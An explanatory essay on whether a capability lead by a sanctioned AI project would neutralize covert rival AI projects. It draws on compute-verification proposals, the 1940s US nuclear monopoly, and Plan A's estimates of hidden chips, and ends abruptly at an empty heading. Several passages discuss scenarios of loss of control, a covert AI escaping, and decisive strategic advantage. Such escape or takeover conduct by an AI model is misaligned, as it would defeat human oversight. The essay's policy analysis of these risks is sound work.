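# Would a large capability lead make covert rival AI projects harmless?

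## What does the argument claim, and what would "harmless" mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Building them takes a great deal of compute (chips, data centers and electricity), so most proposals for international control rely on inspectors to count the chips, monitor the data centers and stop training runs that the agreement forbids. The obvious objection is that somebody will cheat. A government could hide some of its chips in a building that inspectors don't know about and train AI there.

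Catching every such project looks out of reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training takes thousands of these chips. But 16 of them fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a search would have to be very thorough to miss nothing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A describes a US–China agreement, expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be traced and has to plan around the rest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Detection also gets harder over time, because better chips and algorithms let a smaller hidden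 facility do the work of a larger one.

### The argument in steps

One reply accepts that inspectors will miss things and relies on a lead instead. Suppose an agreement permits one AI development effort, or a group of monitored efforts: the sanctioned project. Somebody else runs a covert project, an effort hidden from the agreement's inspectors, usually with a state behind it. The argument then runs:

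1. The sanctioned project is far ahead of any covert project.
2. It stays ahead for as long as the agreement has to last.
3. Those who run it can turn the lead into action, by detecting a covert project, outcompeting it or neutralizing it.
4. So a covert project that the inspectors miss does little damage, and inspection need not be perfect.

The third premise needs its own defence, separate from the first two. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a plan in which the United States races to control AI development worldwide. It lists keeping the lead and converting it into a decisive advantage over other actors as separate difficulties. The three ways of converting a lead also rest on quite different assumptions.

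Detection means using the sanctioned project's AI to find hidden projects better than human inspectors can. This assumes that a hidden project leaves traces, that AI can interpret them where people cannot, and that it does so within the response window, which runs from the start of a secret advance until it is too late to respond. An August 2026 War on the Rocks article on the lessons of arms control also discusses whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. Better detection makes undetected projects rarer, but it does not protect against those that remain.

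Outcompeting a covert project means leaving it nothing to gain, because the sanctioned project's systems already do everything better. This assumes that an AI's danger depends on its capability relative to other AIs, so a weaker AI is harmless. It also assumes that governments actually use their better systems in their economies and defences.

Neutralizing a covert project means removing its ability to do serious harm, by stopping it, disabling it or defending against what it builds. To stop or disable it, somebody must find it, be able to reach it, and be willing to act against a state that may have nuclear weapons. Defenders don't need to know where the project is, but they do need to guess what threats to prepare for. If nobody ever finds the project, the argument therefore depends on competition and defence alone.

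Imperfect inspection could also work by deterring cheating, which doesn't require a superior AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of a pause between two rival countries. In one example, using payoffs Gan assumes, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating not worth trying. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so deterrence makes a covert project less likely to start but doesn't settle what happens if one does.

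### Where the idea comes from

Some authors wanted regulation to slow the approach to an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical burst of progress that begins when AI systems design their own successors. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such regulation, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) took up this dispute and asked how AI differs from the nuclear case.

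Two years later, in an extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described both the hope and the main objection to it. During an intelligence explosion, they argued, a rival only a few months behind may be many technological generations behind. A gap that large is much more likely than a single-generation lead to let the leading power safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" afterwards. But they also warned that verification would need extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers, and that a covert intelligence explosion could let a treaty violator withstand later sanctions. Rapid progress would therefore protect whichever project got there first, even if it was violating the treaty.

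Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the discussion much of its vocabulary. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and a decisive strategic advantage is one great enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Bostrom argued that the chance of one project gaining such an advantage depends largely on how fast the transition to superintelligence happens. A fast transition would probably leave one project alone in front, while a slow one would give others time to catch up. He also considered whether the winner would form a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order.

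In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky did not assume that a single project has to win. He divided AI developers into cautious and incautious ones and hoped that the cautious ones would together always have the power to contain the rest. They would probably need powerful AI to do this, since holding back entirely would leave the incautious developers with the better systems. But they should deploy it only once they had good reason to think it was safe. This adds a condition to the third premise, that the leader must consider its best system safe enough to use against rivals.

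### What it means to be ahead

People usually state a lead in months, which can mean either calendar lag or catch-up time. Gan distinguishes both from the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the leader's best system and the follower's at one moment. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped.

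Suppose some index of ability puts the leader at 100 and the follower at 40, and both gain 10 points a month. The capability gap is 60 points and the calendar lag is six months. One might expect the follower to need six months to draw level with a leader that stopped, but part of its speed comes from the leader. Say that 2 of its 10 points come from its own research and 8 from diffusion: what it gains from the leader's knowledge through publication, staff movement, imitation or theft. As the gap closes there is less left to copy. With 30 points to go, diffusion brings 4 points a month, and near the end almost nothing. In the simplest form of Gan's model the catch-up time is

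T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, a is the follower's own research per month, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Here G is 60, a is 2 and δ is 8/60, or about 0.133, so T comes to 7.5 × ln 5, about 12 months. The catch-up time is twice the calendar lag.

Gan's main scenario has the same shape, with a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. He took both figures from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so the 81 percent of the follower's early progress that he attributes to diffusion is a model output, not a measurement.

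If the leader stops advancing, the follower's catch-up time is how long the lead will last. If the leader keeps advancing, what matters is whether the gap widens or narrows. The length of a lead in months also doesn't determine what the leader can do with it, because six months may be a modest edge when progress is slow and, on Shulman and Armstrong's reasoning, several generations of technology when it is fast.

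### Three kinds of regime

Under a general halt, no permitted project advances the frontier. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, propose prohibiting any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in the run), requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restricting research that leads toward superintelligence. Permitted systems would have only the lead they had when the halt began, and a covert project that continued would reduce it. The proposal therefore relies on finding chips and, if necessary, disrupting a project that breaks the rules. Whether this makes a halt weaker than a regime in which the leader keeps advancing is a separate dispute.

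A capped and monitored advance lets development continue below a limit. In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, existing companies keep training AI in data centers that the other side can audit, under a ceiling on capability that the United States and China raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at roughly the level of the best human minds. The sanctioned project here is a group of efforts, and its lead over a covert project can grow as the ceiling rises. The plan also makes research transparent and offers the resulting systems to the whole world, which reassures the parties but gives a covert project a great deal to copy.

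The third possibility is a single joint project, in which the parties pool their compute and researchers to avoid racing each other. The argument from a lead fits this arrangement best, because there is one leader and no lawful rival. The arrangement also relies most heavily on one organisation, with no second lawful project to act as a check. A joint project differs from the American national project that Barnett and Scher consider, in which one government tries to control AI development everywhere. They judge that the national project carries a low risk of misuse by malicious or incautious actors but a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of locking in a bad political order.

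None of these regimes exists. As of late 2026 there is no sanctioned project, only voluntary accords and a dialogue between the United States and China. Any claim about how far ahead a sanctioned project would be is therefore hypothetical for now. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed was missing, and Plan A is a scenario in which the two countries reach an agreement in 2029.

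### Four harms

A covert project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, lose control of its own AI, or help somebody make weapons capable of mass casualties. Suspicion of the project could also break the agreement, regardless of what the project had built. A large lead affects each of these risks differently.

The argument is strongest when the feared harm is a decisive strategic advantage, because a project far behind the leader does not have one. Gan's model suggests that the argument could hold even if the follower temporarily took the lead. If the follower advances in secret from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits out the whole term, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen position. But after restarting, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its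 own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. This result is not reassuring if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something decisive before the leader restarts.

Loss of control depends on how capable the covert AI is and how well its makers understand it. Being behind helps for a while, since a weak system is less able to escape or do great damage, but that protection ends when the covert project reaches a dangerous level, however far ahead the leader is by then. For this reason, Gan treats the follower as an independent source of catastrophe. He models a 24-month mutual pause, after which development resumes, under two assumptions. The probability of a global catastrophe is 7 percent if the first country to finish thereby ends the danger from both programs, for instance by a defensive intervention, and 79 percent if the other country's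 program continues to completion. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and come from a scenario that starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe under unrestrained development. Because the pause is the same in both runs, the whole difference comes from assuming that the winner can neutralize the danger from the other program. This is the third premise, and Gan says explicitly that he assumes it in his model and does not derive it.

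An AI that can help design a pathogen is just as useful for that purpose when a better AI exists elsewhere. The better AI might help produce vaccines and other defences, and if those were in place before an attack, the lead would greatly reduce the danger. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this defence because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

Suspicion of a covert project can cause an agreement to fail even if no such project exists. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others are not running secret programs, and a government that cannot get it may restart its own work. Doubt alone does not necessarily end an agreement, since arms-control scholars have long considered how much uncertainty is politically acceptable, as War on the Rocks notes. A lead could make governments more tolerant of doubt if they share control of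 the sanctioned project and believe that it can protect them. But a government that fears another controls the project has more reason to start its own covert project as the lead grows.

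## Did the American nuclear lead keep secret rivals in check?

Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb, while the Soviet Union was secretly building one. This is the closest historical test of the argument that a large lead makes covert rival projects harmless. A major limitation is that no agreement banned the Soviet program and no inspectors were looking for it on Soviet soil, so these years mostly show what a lead can do without inspection. In 1946, the United States proposed a plan that would have combined its lead with inspection.

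### A plan to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, chaired its five consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, former director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that inspections alone could not enforce an agreement among nations not to build bombs. Nuclear power and bomb material require many of the same production steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. Guarding against diversion at a single uranium separation plant might take 300 inspectors.

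The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the ore was for.

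The Authority also had to lead the world in nuclear research, so the plan partly anticipated the argument from a lead. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on an unknown principle. The separation plants of 1946 were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but no law of nature required this. If somebody invented a smaller kind of plant, the Authority had to know about it first. The consultants wanted this lead mainly for detection and did not expect it to disable a secret program by itself.

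The last safeguard was the time other countries would have to respond to a violation. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, with at most a token guard. A government could seize the plants on its territory, but everyone would notice, and other countries would have plants of their own. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the offender would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Later arms-control agreements used a similar standard, under which inspectors need only catch a violation in time for others to respond.

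### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and its lead in research. His main addition was automatic punishment for countries that broke the atomic rules. The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto penalties, and Baruch wanted no veto in these cases. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the consultants had gone. Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

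Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted the bombs destroyed first. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported his counter-proposal for a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. Some other delegates also privately called the veto clause unrealistic, according to Time's *international faces to the sun*, a report from that summer.

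A milder plan might also have failed. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had already decided in 1945 to push for a bomb. Barnard and colleagues wrote that if all the plants were in the United States, other nations could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programs of their own. The American lead was thus one reason for the secret Soviet program that it would have had to keep in check.

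### Four years instead of eight

Barnard and colleagues expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. American intelligence had expected it later, and its estimates got worse with time. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them through the CIA's estimates office:

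| Date of estimate | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same, five days before the test |

The analysts gave the most weight to uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, containing 50 percent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Washington and London had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet program was short of uranium. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of.

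Analysts did have good evidence of a large Soviet program. In early 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity helps to separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury knows of no non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts also inferred that two plutonium reactors were under construction, but then decided that the country had too little uranium to run them. In June 1947, their worst case was a Soviet bomb in January 1950, only four months after the actual first test, but they didn't consider it likely.

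American intelligence was also unclear about other parts of the Soviet program. The CIA knew that the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale, but not that they had chosen a graphite reactor to produce plutonium, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. A declassified July 1949 estimate in the National Security Archive mentions evidence of a finished plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium, but still gives mid-1950 as the earliest date for a bomb.

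So the Soviets hid how far the program had got, but not that it existed. This partly supports Barnard and colleagues' belief that a country could not hide the whole effort from mine to bomb. Under their plan, any such effort would have been illegal, so knowing that it existed would have been enough. Without the plan, the Soviet program was legal, and Washington needed to know when it would produce a bomb.

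The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, though the Soviets had advantages that the Americans had lacked, including the knowledge that a bomb could work and spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents on the test, estimates that intelligence on the American program saved the Soviets a year or two. Without spies, then, they would have needed five or six years. Acheson's committee had worried that disclosing information for the UN talks might shorten a rival's five-year program by up to a year. Theft shortened the American lead by at least as much as that disclosure would have, and the United States got no agreement in return.

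### How the test came to light

The discovery depended on a monitoring system that was only just ready. In 1947 the US Army gave its air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear work, and an interim network was operating routinely by spring 1949. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust. Technicians found traces on the filters, which set off the system's 112th alert. The 111 earlier alerts all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

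More flights followed, some of them British, and a navy project found debris in rainwater. Laboratories analysed the samples, and meteorologists traced the air back to its source. The bomb had used plutonium and had exploded in the last days of August. Truman announced it on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The agency's director later told Congress that his estimate was only a few months off, which is fair only if he meant the earliest date rather than the most probable one.

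Burr says that the Soviets kept the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own nuclear work, and that they did not know about the detection system. The system worked well, but because it detected explosions, it could not reveal a program until that program tested a bomb. By the time anyone examined the plane's filters, it was too late to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power.

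The United States stayed ahead for several more years. The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. But even a small arsenal mattered. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, when the American stockpile was still far larger.

### Why the United States did not strike

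Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an untrusted country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In March he signed the letter recommending the consultants' plan. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should be ready to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that such ideas had considerable support among American officials and officers around 1950.

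People who favored using force against the Soviet Union before the American nuclear monopoly ended had a serious argument. They saw that the monopoly would end and that force would be much more dangerous afterwards. The monopoly ended sooner than official estimates predicted. If a limited strike could have stopped the Soviet program for good, waiting did great harm.

But the United States had few atomic bombs in the first years after the war. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg counted two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. They were stored unassembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. About 30 aircraft could carry them in 1948.

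The United States also did not know which sites to bomb. The secret police ran the Soviet facilities, deep inside the country, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field reported that no useful scientific information was coming out. Letters and returning German scientists had revealed some sites, including a uranium works at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Bombing those would have damaged the program, but nobody in Washington could say by how much. The mistaken estimates also made the decision seem less urgent, because they suggested there were several more years in which to make it.

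A strike would probably have started a general war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to force a surrender. Soviet armies would still have been able to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe.

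Political restraint also weighed against preventive war. Barnard and colleagues had listed America's reluctance to start wars as a disadvantage in a world of atomic surprise attacks. NSC 68, the government's major strategy review of April 1950, called for a military build-up but rejected preventive war, partly because most Americans would find it unacceptable. In a public speech that summer, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, after he talked to a newspaper about destroying the Soviet atomic sites.

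### What carries over to AI

The intelligence error could easily happen again. Analysts had a good measure of one scarce input they thought they controlled, and they trusted that measure over evidence that the Soviet Union had found another supply. People who estimate a covert AI project from known chip sales could make the same mistake. A government that fears the leader would also have the same motive for secrecy, and the leader might again hesitate to attack a major power on uncertain evidence.

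A covert AI project could go from its first success to large-scale use with much less warning than the consultants counted on. Baruch assumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb, and after its first test the Soviet Union needed years to build an arsenal because reactors produce plutonium slowly. An AI developer can copy a trained system as quickly as a file, and then needs only enough compute to run the copies. Theft would also help an AI project more than it helped the Soviets. Fuchs gave them designs, but they still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a trained model has the finished product.

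Another difference favours the leader. The United States could not use its bombs to design better ones or to find Soviet reactors, so its nuclear lead did not compound by itself. AI systems might speed up research on their successors and sift the sort of evidence that analysts dismissed in 1947. A sanctioned project's lead could then grow over time, as the intelligence explosion that Shulman and Armstrong described would allow. But a covert project with a good enough system could start to speed up its own research too.

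## How far behind would a covert AI project be?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that describes Plan A, and a supplement on covert projects give the fullest published estimate for a covert AI project. They estimate that a government that hid as many chips as it could would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The estimate starts from chips because they are a scarce input, much as American estimates of the Soviet bomb started from uranium.

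The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not predict it. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing, and their agreement delays it until 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the steps. In 2029, the owners of large data centers and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops, though companies may keep running the models they already have. When training resumes in 2030, developers must publish almost all their research, and regulators steer them toward bigger training runs and away from better algorithms. In 2035, AI development pauses at the level of the top human experts for about five years while researchers work out how to make anything stronger safe. Five of Plan A's authors put the odds of it happening at between 3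 and 15 percent.

Under the plan, most progress is meant to come from bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, partly as a defence against covert projects. Anyone who learns of a better algorithm can use it, and nobody can take it back, whereas extra chips help only the people who have them.

### How many chips could a government hide?

The tracing begins with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which cost about $100 million. Within a year, inspectors account for the chips of every company that owns more than about 2,800, or 0.001 percent of the world's compute. According to Hamamoto, inspectors at first can't trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or the owners have retired the chips. Satellite images of data centers help them trace half of these. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty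 to anyone who comes forward.

The published figures for how much would stay hidden look inconsistent, mainly because they are percentages of different totals. In Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, first applies the figure of 98.5 percent to all existing chips and later to China's chips. When he discusses the danger of a covert project, the remaining 1.5 percent is the share of its own compute that China has hidden. The authors assume that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5 percent of the world's total would be 3 million. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5 percent of China's total would be only 300,000. Hamamoto points out that the 98.5 percent figure comes from Alexander, while in the scenario itself each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of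 AI compute.

According to a passage in the supplement that a reader quoted back to the authors, they are 80 percent confident that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips one year before the agreement, and competent American enforcement. The same reader cited a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one of the authors replied that this figure did not yet account for detection. In the branch of the scenario where China runs a covert project, the authors assume about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the world's stock.

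The one-year head start matters because a government that saw an agreement coming three years ahead could divert chips for longer, and could do so before anyone had begun to count them.

### From chips to years

The covert branch seems to give China AI at the level of top experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The lawful projects reach the level of top experts in 2035, about eight years earlier. Their lead is smaller by the end, because lawful development toward superintelligence resumes only in 2040, and a delay of four or five years would eliminate the lead. Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten, saying that the agreement should achieve its purpose before the covert project has had a decade to work.

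In the scenario's unrestrained race, an AI that can take over programming arrives in early 2030, and superintelligence follows in early 2031. Plan A stops the race at about the start of that final year, so one reader couldn't understand why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work.

One of the authors answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. The final stretch of the race lasts only about a year because AI does the research. In the scenario, according to Hamamoto, AI software research runs at 5 times today's pace in early 2030, 250 times by late 2030 and 10,000 times by early 2031. A developer needs chips to run the AI researchers and more chips for their experiments, so a covert project with few chips has fewer researchers, and they wait longer for results.

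Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. It is only an illustration and is not the AI Futures Project's model. The authors assume that about half of the world's compute goes to AI research, which is 100 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that the covert project uses all of its 500,000 for research. It then has 1/200 as much. If research speed rises with compute to the power α, the covert project is slower by a factor of

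slowdown = 200^α

With α at 0.5, speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project needs four times the chips to work twice as fast. The covert project is about 14 times slower, so one year of research takes it 14 years. If it starts in 2030, it finishes in 2044. The match with the scenario's date is partly luck, because a small change in α changes the answer a lot. With α at 0.3, the covert project is about 5 times slower and finishes in 2035. With α at 0.7, it is about 41 times slower and doesn't finish until the 2070s.

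Nobody has measured α for research that AI does by itself. Doubling the number of chips usually brings less than twice the progress, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and because researchers try their best ideas first. This is a reason to expect α to be below 1. But automation probably raises α, because extra chips can then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

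The comparison with half the world's compute may also overstate the lawful side's advantage. In a race, no single company has 100 million H100-equivalents for research. If the leading company had 20 million and reached superintelligence in a year, the covert project would have 1/40 as much compute as the company whose work it was repeating. Under the square-root rule, it would need about six years. The comparison with half the world's compute fits Plan A better, because lawful developers under that plan share their research and so work almost as one project.

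### What smuggling shows about hidden chips

The smuggling of banned chips into China is a partial test of how much hardware can be moved undetected. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

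To reach this figure, Epoch AI, a research institute, first added up the chips involved in cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI then guessed what share of smuggling becomes public. It used a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

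The other approach starts from the Chinese market. Reporters had found dozens of vendors, so Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 from the first method. It is encouraging that the estimates roughly agree, but both rely on a guess about unobserved activity.

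Trade records reveal much less of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, used them to identify 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case alone.

How worrying this is for Plan A depends on whether we consider the number of smuggled chips or their share of the world's stock. If both sets of figures are right, that stock grows about ninefold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2029. Even if China had kept all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents working and hidden from inspectors, they would be only a third of one percent of the 2029 stock, which is close to what the covert branch assumes. But if smugglers kept up with the market and moved 3 percent of the 2029 stock, they would have 6 million H100-equivalents, twice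 the top of the supplement's range.

The next table applies the earlier arithmetic to three amounts of hidden compute, always against 100 million H100-equivalents of open research.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Times slower, α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 3.5 | 8 | 19 |
| 6 million | 3% | 2.3 | 4 | 7 |

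In the bottom row, a lead of more than a decade needs a very high α or some other obstacle to the covert project.

Smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen under an agreement. The smugglers had to evade American export officials but not inspectors inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Plan A would put inspectors there and make chip factories report every sale. On the other hand, the smugglers were mostly private brokers. A government hiding chips could use its military sites and intelligence services, and punish anyone who talked.

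### Keeping a hidden project running

Chips break, and a covert project would struggle to replace them. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year (an assumed rate), about 35 percent would be left after ten years. Under the square-root rule, its research would run at about 60 percent of its starting speed by then. This would add years to the project but wouldn't stop it.

New chips reaching a covert project could matter more than the failure of its old ones. Scher and colleagues would rely on the small number of companies in the chip supply chain to track new chips from the factory, and Plan A does much the same. But Plan A also lets the lawful stock of chips grow enormously. Hamamoto reports that it reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, which is 120,000 times the covert project's compute. If one chip in 100,000 disappeared after leaving the factory, 600,000 H100-equivalents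 would go missing, more than the covert project started with. Inspectors would have to keep losses far below any percentage discussed in Plan A for the existing stock.

A government could try to make its own chips in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts only hundreds to thousands of experts who can contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. The paper adds that building a state-of-the-art chip industry without them would be very hard, and that governments could check that they are not working on secret projects. The shortage would also affect a covert project's AI research. The project could not advertise for staff, and its researchers could not openly discuss their problems with colleagues elsewhere. But it could still read everything that lawful projects publish, and people could be trained in the large lawful industry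 that Plan A would leave in place. The shortage would also matter less once the project's own AI could do most of the work.

Secrecy also makes it harder to work at scale. Large data centers need conspicuous power supplies and are big enough to show up in satellite images, so a government might spread half a million H100-equivalents over many smaller sites. Those sites could run separate experiments without much trouble, but a single large training run needs fast connections between the chips. The arithmetic above leaves out this limitation, so it overstates how fast a scattered project would be.

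### Algorithms that need fewer chips

The authors accept that a covert project will learn from the research that Plan A makes public. They expect some kinds of progress to spread easily, such as new neural network designs and better ways to adjust a model during training. Others are harder to use elsewhere, including huge collections of practice tasks, software written for particular hardware, and methods that help only in very large training runs. These questions are separate from how quickly a follower can copy a leader and what happens if it steals a finished model.

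Plan A also gives companies less reason to look for better algorithms, since they would have to publish whatever they found. A covert project has a stronger reason to look, because it is short of chips and would not have to share its findings. If a small team can find good algorithms with small experiments, the covert project could gain on the lawful ones while they neglect this research, but if finding them takes many large experiments, its lack of compute would hold it back here as well.

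Even ordinary progress makes a fixed number of chips more useful every year. Take a training run that would have needed 200 times the covert project's compute in 2029. The time before the project can do it on its original chips depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, assuming the improved methods reach the project:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the run fits on the hidden chips |
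|---|---|
| One quarter | 18 |
| One half | 8 |
| Two thirds | 5 |

This arithmetic is again only illustrative, and it covers a single training run, not all the research that leads up to it. But it shows why Plan A proposes slowing algorithmic progress and why the estimate of a decade depends on that slowdown. The covert project would still reach that level of capability even if the lawful projects could stay ahead the whole time.

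Newer chips add to the problem. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander fears that someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. A few scattered supercomputers would then be enough to train one, and no country could be sure that another was complying. He thinks modest measures could delay this, but preventing it might require authoritarian controls or a general slowdown in economic growth. He therefore wants the agreement to have served its purpose within a few decades. Better algorithms also drive progress, so Scher and colleagues propose limits on research as well as chips.

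A fundamentally better learning method could invalidate the estimate much faster. To learn most things, today's AI systems need far more examples than a person does, so a more efficient method is at least possible. One rough and disputed estimate puts the computing power of a human brain at about 10^15 operations a second, about the same as a single H100. On that estimate, 500,000 H100-equivalents would match 500,000 brains if somebody knew how to use them as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that such a method is likely to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, and that tens of thousands of groups could then train superintelligence.

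Supporters of Plan A mostly doubt that a small group will find a method like this, because many past improvements in algorithms showed their value only at large scale. They may be right about the current kind of AI, but those were improvements to existing methods, and the worry is about a method that replaces them. If Byrnes is right, we can infer very little from the ratio of 1 to 200 about how far behind a covert project would be, however carefully inspectors count the chips.

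### When the agreement starts

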